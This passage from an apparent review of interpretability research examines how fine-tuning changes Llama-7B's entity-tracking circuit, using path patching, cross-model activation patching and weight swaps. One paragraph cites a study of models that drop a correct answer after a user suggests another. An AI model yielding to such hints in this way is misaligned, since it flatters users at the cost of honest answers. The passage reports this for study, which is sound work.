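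The best evidence that training strengthened the old circuit is still that its 72 heads alone score higher in Goat-7B (73%) than the full Llama-7B does (66%). Heads outside the circuit can't explain the gap, because the ablation holds them at their average outputs. Training must have changed something the old circuit uses, either the weights of its heads or the MLP blocks, which run as usual in this test. The seven-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, so in one model it could just possibly be chance. It is more convincing because FLoat-7B, which Prakash and colleagues trained without LoRA, shows almost the same gap.

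### Searching again from scratch

Running Llama-7B's circuit in a fine-tuned model can't show what else that model uses, so Prakash and colleagues repeated the whole search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. They found the same four groups of heads, at the same token positions and connected in the same way. But each circuit has 175 heads, compared with 72 in Llama-7B, again counting a head once for each token where it acts.

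| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B | FLoat-7B | Shared with Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Value Fetcher | 40 | 68 | 27 | 68 | 27 |
| B, Position Transmitter | 7 | 28 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| C, Position Detector | 20 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 15 |
| D, Structure Reader | 5 | 39 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 | 175 | 54 |

The Goat-7B circuit contains 54 of the 72 heads in the Llama-7B circuit, or 75%. This is far more than chance, since 68 heads picked at random from the model's 1,024 would include only about three of the Llama-7B circuit's 40 Value Fetchers. But a third of those Value Fetchers are missing from the Goat-7B circuit, so Prakash and colleagues overstate the overlap when they call it "approximately" a superset.

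Five of the 13 Value Fetchers missing from Goat-7B's Group A appear in its Group B instead: head 13 of layer 14, heads 13 and 18 of layer 15, and heads 3 and 28 of layer 18. Both groups act at the last token, so these heads still act at the same position and only their group label has changed. Counting them raises the overlap to 59 of 72, or 82%.

A head's new label may not mean that its function has changed. Haklay and colleagues found that head 3 of layer 18 is one of the few heads in Llama-7B that reliably attend to the correct object. If it copies "apple" into the final stream, Value Fetchers in later layers can use the word in their queries, and path patching will show an effect on those queries. The head would then look like a Position Transmitter even though it carries no position information. In FLoat-7B, the same head is in Group A. Of the five heads, only head 13 of layer 15 is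 in Group B in both arithmetic models, so it is the best candidate for a real change of function.

The other losses look like noise. FLoat-7B's Group A also lacks 13 of Llama-7B's 40 Value Fetchers, but only five of them are the same as in Goat-7B. If each model had dropped 13 at random, they would share about four. Both models learned from the same arithmetic data, so if that data made particular heads useless, the two models should have lost mostly the same ones. Head 3 of layer 21, which Prakash and colleagues use to illustrate Group A, is in Goat-7B's circuit but not in FLoat-7B's. Head 5 of layer 15, one of the most reliable Value Fetchers in Llama-7B, is in FLoat-7B's circuit but not in Goat-7B's.

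Counting shared heads is a crude way to compare circuits, and how each circuit performs when run alone is better evidence. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a circuit for the "Mary and John" task that contained at least 90% of the known circuit's components but had a faithfulness of 0%. Conversely, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports faithfulness near 1 after fine-tuning on science questions, although the new circuits kept only 59–73% of the original heads.

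### Did the search make the circuit larger?

The jump from 72 heads to 175 may partly reflect a wider search in the fine-tuned models. Before pruning, Prakash and colleagues started with 200 heads in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B (80, 30, 50 and 40 in Groups A to D), against 90 in Llama-7B. They interpret the jump as a sign that fine-tuning "introduces additional components".

The starting set was therefore 2.2 times as large as Llama-7B's, and the finished circuit is 2.4 times as large. Llama-7B's circuit could not have had more than 90 heads, because the search started with only that many. The problem is clearest in Group D, which seems to have grown from five heads to 39. The search in Llama-7B admitted only five heads to this group, and all five survived pruning. If it had admitted 40, nearly all of them might have survived too.

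*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, avoids this problem by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It then uses the area under the resulting curve. Curves like this for Llama-7B and Goat-7B would show whether Goat-7B needs more heads to reach a given share of its accuracy. Comparing one circuit per model, each with a different cutoff, can't show that.

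The cutoff probably doesn't explain all the new heads, though. The published lists seem to rank heads from the strongest effect to the weakest. If they do, some of the new heads are too strong to have been included only because the search was wider. In Group A, head 4 of layer 30 is ninth in Goat-7B's list and seventh in FLoat-7B's, and head 16 of layer 28 is in the top 15 of both. Neither is among Llama-7B's 40 Value Fetchers. They could have been among the ten that Prakash and colleagues pruned from that group, but it is at least as likely that arithmetic training made these heads matter more.

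The new Value Fetchers also tend to be in later layers. Llama-7B has none after layer 29, while Goat-7B has 11 in the last two layers and FLoat-7B has six.

### Were the extra heads already helping?

Fine-tuning can't literally add a head. All 1,024 were in Llama-7B from the start, so "added" can only mean that a head with little effect on the task before training has more effect afterwards. To show that, one has to measure the same heads in both models. Prakash and colleagues come close to doing this by running all three circuits in all four models. These are the percentages of correct answers:

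| Model | Whole model | Llama-7B circuit | Goat-7B circuit | FLoat-7B circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 | 77 | 69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 76 | 70 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 81 | 76 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 79 | 82 |

Replacing the old circuit with Goat-7B's own raises accuracy from 73% to 81% in Goat-7B and from 66% to 77% in Llama-7B. So the extra heads in Goat-7B's circuit help at least as much in Llama-7B, which never had the arithmetic training. That training can't have created all of them, and a wider search in Llama-7B would probably have found many of them.

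The results for FLoat-7B's circuit fit better with training having brought in new heads. Its extra heads add ten points in FLoat-7B but only three in Llama-7B, which is within the noise. The difference between these gains is also uncertain, since each score has a standard error of about two points. Still, changing all the weights may have added heads to the circuit that LoRA did not.

The comparison above mixes the effect of adding new heads with the effect of dropping 18 old ones. Researchers could easily separate the two by starting with the 72 old heads, adding the new ones one group at a time, and recording the gain in each model.

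### What the larger circuits still miss

Both new circuits recover almost all of their model's accuracy, with a faithfulness of 0.99 for Goat-7B and 1.0 for FLoat-7B. To check whether the circuits left anything out, Prakash and colleagues repeated the completeness test, removing each group of heads from the circuit and from the whole model. Each model loses its own version of the group, so Goat-7B loses 68 Value Fetchers and Llama-7B loses 40.

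| Heads removed | Llama-7B, whole | Goat-7B, whole | Goat-7B, circuit | FLoat-7B, whole | FLoat-7B, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66 | 82 | 81 | 82 | 82 |
| Group A | 19 | 41 | 21 | 51 | 8 |
| Group B | 23 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| Group C | 4 | 6 | 11 | 19 | 7 |
| Group D | 58 | 62 | 63 | 68 | 57 |

Without its Value Fetchers (Group A), Llama-7B does little better than guessing. FLoat-7B still gives the right answer 51% of the time, even with many more heads removed. The wider search can't explain FLoat-7B's higher accuracy, because removing more heads should lower accuracy more. Other heads in the arithmetic models must be able to fetch the object, either as backups or as a normal part of the process.

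This may be the study's strongest sign that fine-tuning spread the work over more heads. But the 13 old Value Fetchers that dropped out of each model's Group A still run in this test and could be doing some of the fetching. Removing the old and new Value Fetchers together would settle whether they are.

The pattern is reversed for Group B. The arithmetic models do worse without their Position Transmitters than Llama-7B does without its own, and the gap between model and circuit nearly disappears. The simplest explanation is that ten starting places were too few for this group in Llama-7B, so the search missed other heads that bring the position to the last token.

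### Do the heads do the same jobs?

The heads seem to keep their roles after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues took the heads that had passed the object and position tests in Llama-7B and patched the same heads in the three fine-tuned models. In every model, patching the Value Fetchers made the answer follow the object from the other prompt, and patching the Position Transmitters and Position Detectors made it follow the position.

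The Value Fetchers scored higher at their job in all three fine-tuned models than in Llama-7B, with a 20% improvement in Goat-7B. The position heads scored about the same in Vicuna-7B and Goat-7B as in Llama-7B, and were clearly better only in FLoat-7B.

The object test suggests that fine-tuning mainly improved the fetching, but it can't establish this by itself. The Value Fetchers can supply the alternate prompt's object only if they retrieved it when the model processed that prompt. If Goat-7B's earlier heads direct them to the right place more often, the Value Fetchers will score higher even if they haven't improved. Separating these two explanations requires moving activations between models, which CMAP does.

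Prakash and colleagues also ran DCM on the new circuits to see what the extra heads do. The table shows how many heads DCM selected in each group, using the object test for Group A and the position test for Groups B and C.

| Group | Llama-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, object test | 40 of 40 | 56 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| B, position test | 5 of 7 | 15 of 28 | 13 of 29 |
| C, position test | 14 of 20 | 18 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
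| D | none | none | none |

The groups again have the same roles, and more heads pass the test for their group (89 in Goat-7B and 95 in FLoat-7B, compared with 59 in Llama-7B). But the circuits are also larger, with 175 heads each instead of 72, so the share that passes falls from 82% in Llama-7B to 51% in Goat-7B and 54% in FLoat-7B. Nearly half of each larger circuit therefore has no established function. Many of those heads are in Group D, whose role was already unknown. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the additional heads "implement the exact same functionality", which is right for many of them but too strong a claim about all of them.

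The tests could also have missed a change, such as a greater reliance on reflexive pointers. So "the same jobs" means that the known jobs are still done in the same places, though there may be others.

Head 23 of layer 11 is a small piece of evidence for continuity at the level of single heads. It belongs to Groups B, C and D in Llama-7B and in both arithmetic models. Whatever operation it performs, it remained useful at all three tokens after fine-tuning.

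### Heads that work against the right answer

Surprisingly, Llama-7B does better at the task when most of its heads are disabled. The whole model scores 66%, but it scores 77% when the only heads left active are those in Goat-7B's circuit, which gives a faithfulness of 77 / 66 = 1.17. Vicuna-7B shows the same effect, with a faithfulness of 1.13.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that Llama-7B and Vicuna-7B contain negative heads, which make the correct object less likely. The circuit search excludes these heads by design, so mean ablation disables them along with everything else outside the circuits.

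Heads like this exist in other models. Two of the heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" and then lower its score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces this behaviour to what earlier heads have written. When the researchers replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name-copying heads, the negative heads stopped attending more to "Mary" than to "John". In the boxes task, a similar head might respond to the Value Fetchers' output by lowering the score of "apple". This usually wouldn't change the answer, but it could if "apple" was only slightly ahead.

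Opposing heads can also be useful. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied models that learn from examples to label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". About two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B make the model less likely to choose whichever label it saw most recently. Removing them nearly triples the model's preference for the right label, but also leaves it biased towards the latest one. A head that lowers Llama-7B's score on the box task by a few points might be correcting a similar bias in ordinary text.

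Adding a single head can noticeably change a circuit's faithfulness. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines sums in which every answer is off by one. Adding six heads to the circuit for this task raised its faithfulness from 78% to 89%, but adding a seventh lowered it to 82%.

But nobody has identified a negative head in Llama-7B's boxes task, and the 77% may have a more ordinary explanation. Many heads may add noise, for example by attending to a random object from the list. This noise wouldn't systematically oppose the right answer, but it would sometimes make the model get a close decision wrong. Replacing these heads' outputs with a constant average would remove the noise and raise accuracy. The size of the effect may also depend on the kind of ablation, as it did when Miller and colleagues retested the GPT-2 small circuit.

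The original path patching results should already contain the evidence to decide whether the negative heads are real or noise. A head with a clearly positive score made the correct object less likely, and Prakash and colleagues could disable just those heads in Llama-7B. If accuracy rose well above 66%, those heads really would be suppressing the correct answer. If the same gain required removing hundreds of unremarkable heads, noise would be the better explanation.

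The perfect faithfulness of Llama-7B's own circuit looks partly like a coincidence, because the circuit leaves out both heads that help and heads that hurt, and their effects cancel. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness either to find the parts that help with a task or to find every part that affects it. A score of 1.17 is excellent for the first purpose but an error for the second, because a circuit that beats the full model has left out parts that hurt the model's performance.

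This also raises the possibility that much of the benefit of arithmetic training comes from less interference by other heads, and only a small part from improvements in the circuit. Goat-7B beats Llama-7B by 16 points when each model runs in full, but by only four (81% against 77%) when only Goat-7B's circuit runs in each model. I would not put much weight on this, because the same comparison with FLoat-7B and its circuit leaves a gap of 13 points. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) also gives some evidence against it from another task, where fine-tuning GPT-2 small made its negative heads stronger.

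### What was new?

After arithmetic training, Goat-7B still uses Llama-7B's circuit to find the apple, since that circuit's 72 heads alone reach 73% accuracy in Goat-7B. Information also moves along the same path, and the heads on that path pass on the same kinds of information where the tests were conclusive.

The work does seem to be spread more widely after fine-tuning. FLoat-7B still scores 51% without its Value Fetchers, which suggests that more heads in the arithmetic models can fetch the object. A few late heads have probably also become important. The increase from 72 heads to 175 is a poor measure of this change, since much of the increase could come from the wider search.

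## Which step of the circuit does fine-tuning improve?

Arithmetic training probably improves the position signal, because Llama-7B answers more accurately when it receives a fine-tuned model's version of that signal. The Value Fetcher heads may have improved too, but the evidence is weaker. Copying their outputs from Goat-7B into Llama-7B closes the whole gap between the two models, but those outputs already contain Goat-7B's answer.

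Both results come from cross-model activation patching (CMAP), which Prakash and colleagues introduced to find out which step accounts for the higher accuracy.

### How CMAP works

Ordinary activation patching copies activations between runs of one model on different prompts. Cross-model activation patching (CMAP) instead copies them between the original and fine-tuned models, run on the same prompt. Because the prompt is the same, a patch can change the result only if fine-tuning changed the outputs of the patched heads.

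For one group of heads and a prompt that asks what Box F contains, the procedure is:

1. Run the prompt through Goat-7B and save the output of each head in the group, at the token where the group acts.
2. Run the same prompt through Llama-7B, replacing the outputs of the same heads at the same token with the saved ones. Everything else in Llama-7B runs on its own weights.
3. Check whether Llama-7B now answers "apple".
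4. Repeat this with other prompts, and compare the accuracy with Llama-7B's usual 66% and Goat-7B's 82%.

Prakash and colleagues repeated this with FLoat-7B as the source. They used the larger circuits from the arithmetic models and patched only the heads that had passed the test for their group's function. Group D has no known function, so they patched all of its heads.

| Group | Heads patched from Goat-7B | Heads patched from FLoat-7B | Reported gain in Llama-7B |
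|---|---|---|---|
| A, Value Fetcher | 56 | 60 | full, to the fine-tuned model's level |
| B, Position Transmitter | 15 | 13 | substantial, but smaller |
| C, Position Detector | 18 | 22 | none mentioned |
| D, Structure Reader | 39 | 38 | none mentioned |

"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" concludes that the fine-tuned models send "augmented positional information" and fetch an "enhanced representation" of the correct object. It also speculates that the improvement comes partly from heads that fine-tuning added to the circuit and partly from better encoding by the original heads. The paper's patching experiments can't separate these two effects, because each patch copies the outputs of old and new heads together. Patching only the Value Fetcher heads that Goat-7B shares with Llama-7B would be an easy way to check.

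### Why can Llama-7B use Goat-7B's activations?

It is somewhat surprising that this works, because a head outputs a vector that is useful only if later layers can decode it. Goat-7B could have learned to represent "apple" along a different direction in the residual stream, or with much larger vectors. Its head outputs would then have been close to noise for Llama-7B's later layers.

Goat-7B's activations are probably compatible with Llama-7B because Goat-7B started with exactly Llama-7B's weights and learning arithmetic required little change to how it represents objects such as apples. Activations from FLoat-7B, which was fine-tuned without LoRA, also work, so the compatibility doesn't depend on LoRA.

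Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether instruction tuning rotates a model's internal representations, using five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. If it did, correcting for the rotation should have changed the effect of swapping activations between the models in each pair. The average effect barely changed, from 1.609 logits before the correction to 1.615 after it.

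But base and fine-tuned models aren't always compatible. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied the keys and values for earlier tokens between base models and their LoRA fine-tunes. The patched models mostly stayed coherent. On one task, though, turning requests into structured commands, the fine-tuned models got stuck in repetition loops in 17–41% of outputs when they used the base model's keys and values throughout.

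A failed patch can mean either that a group didn't improve or that the old model can't use its new outputs, so the lack of a reported gain from Groups C and D is only weak evidence that training left them unchanged.

### Did the Value Fetchers themselves improve?

Suppose the correct answer is "apple", and Goat-7B gives it but Llama-7B answers "computer". Goat-7B's Value Fetchers have written "apple" into the final stream. Copying their outputs into Llama-7B puts "apple" into its final stream too, almost regardless of where its own heads would have attended. This patch would work even if fine-tuning had left the Value Fetchers' weights unchanged and only improved the position signal they receive.

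Full recovery therefore shows that the gain is already present in these heads' output, and that the rest of Llama-7B can turn that output into the right word. Neither this result nor the 20% gain of Goat-7B's Value Fetchers in the function tests shows that the heads' own weights improved.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes a rough check for this problem. The study uses one model and abstract patterns such as ABA, and patches activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. Accuracy on ABA was 17% without patching. Patching only the heads that retrieve the answer raised it to 67%, and patching the heads for every stage raised it to 88%. If patching had just copied the answer, accuracy should have reached 99%, the model's score with ten examples, so the study infers that the patched model still had to do some of the computation.

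The inference isn't conclusive, because patching only some of the relevant heads could also leave a gap in accuracy. But in the boxes study, patching the Value Fetchers brings Llama-7B up to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, as one would expect if the patch copies the answer.

The Position Transmitter result is more informative because these heads mostly carry a position, so Llama-7B's own Value Fetchers still have to find the object. They do this better with Goat-7B's signal, so at least part of the gain comes from a better signal, which Llama-7B can already use without fine-tuning.

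The five former Value Fetchers in Goat-7B's Group B are probably no longer copying the object itself. A head that copies the object from the other prompt wouldn't make the position test's target more likely, so DCM should have left such heads out of the 15.

We still can't tell whether the Position Transmitters' own weights improved, because these heads might be passing on a better signal from earlier in the model. If patching Group C has no effect, the improvement probably happens after the Group C heads or outside them, for example in an MLP block at the second "F".

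### Swapping weights instead of activations

A more direct test would copy the weights of Goat-7B's Value Fetchers into Llama-7B, where those heads would use Llama-7B's own position signal. If accuracy rose, that would mean fine-tuning had improved the heads themselves. Nobody appears to have published this test for the boxes circuit, but studies of other behaviours have found that swapping weights and swapping activations can identify different parts of a model as important.

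Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two methods on base and instruction-tuned Llama models. They object to relying on activations alone because a component can look important when it merely collects or amplifies what earlier components have written. For each head or MLP neuron, they swapped either its activation or its weights into the base model on the same input, and calculated how much of the difference between the models this restored:

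share restored = (score with the swap − base model's score) / (tuned model's score − base model's score)

The score measures how closely the model's internal state matches a direction associated with following the instruction. When the instruction was to answer in capital letters, activation patching mostly identified heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, while weight patching mostly identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly hurt performance, but restoring them alone recovered little, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The heads were needed to pass the instruction on, but much of what training had changed was in earlier layers.

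In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found a similar split when models judged whether a human or an AI wrote German texts. Post-training (the stages that turn a base model into an assistant) made these judgments worse on average. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one training checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. But when he swapped activations from the middle layers onward, the change transferred with the activations at tokens after the text.

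The same could be true of the boxes circuit. The CMAP experiments patched only attention heads, so fine-tuning might have improved an early MLP block whose effect appears only when the Value Fetchers write their output.

However, late layers can also improve by themselves. Zhou tested this by combining the early state of either the base or the fine-tuned model with the late layers of either one. This gives four combinations, from which one can calculate:

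interaction = (gain from the new late layers on the new early state) − (gain from the new late layers on the old early state)

An interaction near zero means that the fine-tuned model's late layers work about as well with the base model's early state as with the fine-tuned model's own. OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, had an interaction near zero. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the score of its preferred next word, relative to the base model's choice, by 3.43 logits with the base model's state and 3.28 with its own. Across five instruction-tuned models, the average gain was 0.76 logits with the base model's state and 2.44 with the tuned model's own.

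Zhou argues that anyone who traces a change to late layers should test those layers on both early states. The OpenMath2 result shows that mathematics training can produce late layers that don't depend on a better input, but it covers only mathematics, so it doesn't establish how arithmetic training affected box tracking.

The steps of the boxes circuit also can't be divided this cleanly by depth. Goat-7B's Position Transmitters appear as late as layer 19, but 22 of Llama-7B's 40 Value Fetchers are in layer 19 or earlier. To separate the steps, researchers would have to swap the weights of individual heads.

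Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, copied weights between models to study a different behaviour, in which models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." They copied the base model's query and output weights for the attention heads behind this behaviour into the aligned model, and the behaviour barely changed. Copying early layers from a fine-tuned model into its base did change it, so the method could detect an effect.

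Gupta and colleagues point out that a head copied into another model still takes its input from that model. In the boxes circuit, better Value Fetchers might therefore help only when they also get a better position signal. Swapping the weights of Groups A and B separately and then together would test this. Llama-7B suits the test because each head has its own key and value weights. In many newer models, several heads share these weights, which is why Sun and colleagues swapped only query and output weights.

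### Better aim or better copying?

A Value Fetcher can improve by attending to the correct object more often, or by writing that object's name more clearly when it does. CMAP replaces the head's whole output, so it doesn't separate these two improvements.

To separate the effects of attention and values, one could copy only Goat-7B's attention weights into Llama-7B's Value Fetchers, leaving their values unchanged. If this raised Llama-7B's accuracy to 82%, the improvement would be in where the heads attend. One could then copy only the values.

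Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, then patched only the attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original. The heads in the original circuit performed their functions better. After they trained the model on deliberately wrong answers, patching the attention pattern of head 11 in layer 8 into the original model lowered performance, while patching the head's whole output raised it. Patching only outputs would have hidden the harmful change in the head's attention.

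In each of two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between successive training checkpoints. This moved each checkpoint's response to suggested answers 61–73% of the way to the other's. In the first round of controls, some sets of layers also moved it by 63–74%, but they happened to include a layer that contains another important head. In the second round, 20 random sets of six layers per model all moved it by less than 30%.

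Attention patterns themselves depend on earlier layers. In the boxes task, attention to the correct object could become more accurate because the position signal at the final "the" improves, or because the tag at "apple" that the signal must match becomes clearer. The CMAP patches don't test the tag separately, since none of the four groups acts at the object.

Loos and Eberle's method could help locate the improvement. They copied one model's keys and values for every prompt token except the last into another model, which continued from there. In the boxes task, Llama-7B would receive Goat-7B's keys and values for every token before the final "the", then process that last token with its own Position Transmitters and Value Fetchers. If accuracy rose to 82%, the improvement would lie in the computation before the final token.

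They also patched in both directions, to distinguish what is enough to produce a behaviour from what the fine-tuned model relies on. Copying the fine-tuned model's keys and values into the base model mostly transferred habits such as always answering in German, and giving the fine-tuned model the base model's keys and values mostly removed them. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly neither transferred nor disappeared. The published CMAP results for boxes cover only patching from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Patching Llama-7B's position signal into Goat-7B would show how much of the 82% depends on the better signal.

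### Crossing models and prompts

Changing the model and the prompt at the same time would avoid the problem of copying the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this for arithmetic, using pairs of problems that differ in whether a digit is carried. One checkpoint processes the first part of the computation and another finishes it, in all four combinations. The study subtracts the effect of transferring activations from the same problem to remove any disruption caused by mixing the checkpoints. The test is exploratory and uses only 15 pairs of problems, but its design would suit the boxes task well.

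The prompts from the position test are suitable because a patch between them can't simply copy the target word across. Researchers could take the position signal from either Llama-7B or Goat-7B and patch it into either model. If Llama-7B output the target word more often with Goat-7B's signal than with its own, the signal would have improved. If Goat-7B output it more often than Llama-7B with Llama-7B's signal patched into both, Goat-7B would be better at using a position to find an object.

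### Following the groups during training

Measuring the circuit at several points during fine-tuning could show which group improves first. Chhabra and colleagues searched for the circuit in GPT-2 small after different numbers of passes through the training data. They measured how much higher the right name's logit was than the wrong one's, both in the new circuit and with only the original circuit's heads running in the fine-tuned model.

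After three passes, the new circuit had a lead of 11.5, and the original heads differed from it by 2.2, or about 19%. After 25 passes, the lead was 19.45 and the difference was 0.37, or about 2%. So the added heads mattered most early on, and the original ones later accounted for nearly all of the performance. But this model, unlike Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, was trained on the same task used to test it.

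Prakash and colleagues suggest studying these training dynamics in future work. FLoat-7B would be a good place to start, because they could repeat its training and save checkpoints. The better signal would have come first if patching the Position Transmitters from these checkpoints began to help Llama-7B earlier than swapping in the Value Fetchers' weights did.

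## Does the circuit still work when the boxes' contents change?

The circuit only partly works when the boxes' contents change. When a sentence puts a new object into a box, models find that object with a circuit structured like the one in Llama-7B, though many of the heads are different. Removing an object seems to work differently. The model marks the object as removed, which makes it a less likely answer whichever box the question is about. When two boxes swap contents, the model seems to keep the original pairs and redirect its search once it processes the question.

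These results come from two 2026 studies. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang and colleagues studied Code Llama 13B in most detail and checked many of the results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-70B. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg studied swaps in four other models. Neither study used Llama-7B, which rarely names a box's contents correctly after they change.

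### Putting an object into a box

Suppose a prompt lists the peach in Box 1, later includes the sentence "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with a query about Box 1. The peach and the watch are both correct answers. Tang and colleagues ran path patching twice on prompts like this, once to find the heads that make "peach" more likely and once for "watch". Each search found four groups that match Groups A to D. For the watch, Group D acts at the "1" in the put sentence, because that is the earlier mention of the query box, and Group C attends to it from the "1" at the end of the prompt.

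Instead of choosing round numbers of heads, they ranked the heads by effect and kept those before the point where the ranking levelled off. In Code Llama 13B this gave 106 heads for the peach and 118 for the watch. They then compared the two circuits group by group:

overlap coefficient = heads in both groups / heads in the smaller group

For example, Group D has 10 heads in the peach circuit and 21 in the watch circuit. If the circuits shared two of these heads, the coefficient would be 2 / 10 = 0.2. The actual overlap was substantial in Groups A and B but small in Groups C and D, and Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern. So the two circuits share many of the heads that fetch an object at the last token, but few of the heads that determine which object to fetch.

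Different heads can do the same job. To test this, Tang and colleagues took the peach circuit, replaced one group of heads with the matching group from the watch circuit, and mean-ablated everything else. They checked whether "peach" was still among the model's top two words, then did the same in the other direction. In Code Llama, the circuits worked best when Group D was exchanged, even though its two versions share few heads. In Gemma 2 2B, every group except C could be exchanged without much loss.

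Tang and colleagues conclude that Group D binds an object to its box label in both circuits. But exchanging Group D would also have little effect if the circuit barely depended on it, and Llama-7B lost only eight points without its Group D. Comparing the effects of exchanging and removing Group D would help distinguish between these explanations.

Another experiment further supports the binding explanation. At the "1" in the put sentence, Tang and colleagues erased the information that marks the watch as present in Box 1. Doing this in a few early layers stopped the model from naming the watch, but it still named the other objects in the box. The researchers suggest that Group D's heads use this information. That would explain what Group D does in Llama-7B, where it is the only group whose role is still unknown, but nobody has tried the experiment on that model.

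The two circuits also seem to represent position in the same way. In one prompt, the list puts the apple in Box 1 and the jade in Box 2. Later sentences put the map in Box 3 and the photo in Box 1, so Box 1 contains the apple and the photo. An alternate prompt has different objects in a different order, and its correct answers are the second object in the list and the first one put into a box. Patching the final token's residual stream from the alternate prompt into the first prompt made the model favour the objects in those positions, the jade and the map, as expected if the stream carries positions.

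Tang and colleagues then patched only some directions of the residual stream, using a learned mask like the one DCM uses to select heads. They trained one mask to make the model answer with the jade and another to make it answer with the map. Each set of directions worked about as well for the other object, and the two sets overlapped most in layers 15 to 25, where the model uses the position signal. A sentence that puts an object in a box therefore seems to add another entry to the same kind of numbered list.

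However, these circuits explain only the first object in the model's answer. Code Llama's first word was a correct object in 91% of these prompts, but it gave the complete contents in only 19%. It usually gave either the objects from the list or the object from the put sentence, and rarely both. Gemma 2 2B gave the complete contents in 1%.

### Removing an object

Removal is harder to trace because the correct behaviour is to leave a word out, and patching is best at finding components that make a word more likely. Tang and colleagues therefore first compared each object's logit in prompts with and without a remove sentence.

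Surprisingly, the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the prompt, perhaps because it made it clearer that the answer should be one of them. The removed object's logit rose much less, so it fell behind the others. It also fell behind, though by less, when the sentence removed the object from a box the question wasn't about. This happened in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

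To find where this information is stored, they trained 700 linear classifiers, one for each pair of an object and a box. Each classifier takes the activation at one token and predicts whether the object is absent from the box, present in it or removed from it. In a sentence like "Remove the jar from Box 2", the classifiers could detect the removal at both "jar" and "2", most clearly around layers 5 to 10.

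A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so they erased it at one token at a time and let the model answer:

x* = x − Px

Here x is the activation and P projects it onto the directions the classifier uses. In early layers, erasing the information about the removal at "jar" made the model name the jar again. Erasing it at "2" had no effect, even when it was erased in many layers at once.

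The removal tag that matters is therefore on the object. The model reads "jar" before it reaches the box number in that sentence, so the tag can't depend on which box the sentence names. The standard boxes task doesn't expose this problem because each object appears in only one box. If the jar was only ever in Box 2, ruling it out for every box still gives the right answer.

Models don't use the information at the box label, although it would be more accurate. That information gets harder to read as operations accumulate, while the tag on the object stays fairly stable. This might be why models rely on the object, but Tang and colleagues leave the reason open.

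They describe a move as a removal plus a put, so the object gets a removal tag and its new box gets the information that the object is there. If the removal tag suppresses an object everywhere, though, it should also suppress a moved object in its new box. The signal from the new box must sometimes be strong enough to outweigh the tag, but the experiments don't show how the two combine.

They also did not find a circuit for removal. To test whether the remove sentence passes on the object's position, they patched in the sentence from a prompt that removes an object at a different place in the list. The model gave the predicted answer only about 15% of the time, so position is probably not the main signal.

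### Errors that the removal tag predicts

Suppose the list puts the pill in Box 0 and the hat in Box 3. The next sentence is "Remove the hat from Box 0", and the model must then name what Box 3 contains. The hat was never in Box 0, so the answer is still "hat". But the model tags "hat" as removed before it processes "Box 0". At the end of the prompt, the position signal points to the hat, while the tag lowers the hat's logit. If the tag lowers it enough, the model names something else.

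Code Llama 13B made this error in 84% of 300 such prompts and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Tang and colleagues also tested two other situations in which a tag on the object should cause errors. For the prompts the models got wrong, they erased the tag on the object in one layer and counted how often this restored the missing object. The table gives the results for the best layer.

| Situation | Errors, Code Llama 13B | Errors, Llama-3.1-70B | Fixed by erasing the tag, 13B | Fixed, 70B |
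|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill; remove one, ask about the other | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach, put it into another box, ask about that box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first situation is a slightly unfair test, because a reader might assume the writer put "Box 0" by mistake and meant the hat in Box 3. The second is better evidence, because removing a pill from one box clearly shouldn't affect a pill in another, yet both models often leave out the remaining pill. Erasing the tag also brings that pill back in about three quarters of the failures, so the tag probably caused most of them.

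In the third situation the 70B model almost never fails, so a later "put" sentence can override the tag. The smaller model fails often, and erasing the tag fixes only a quarter of its errors. Tang and colleagues think the remaining problem is the order of events, since the correct answer depends on the peach going into the box after it was removed.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg used three boxes. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the items in R and S and asks what Box R contains, so the answer is "sock". They consider two ways in which a model could get there:

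- Global state update. On reading the swap, the model builds a new description of all the boxes, with the sock in R, the rabbit in S and the toy in T. To answer the question, it looks up R in the new description.
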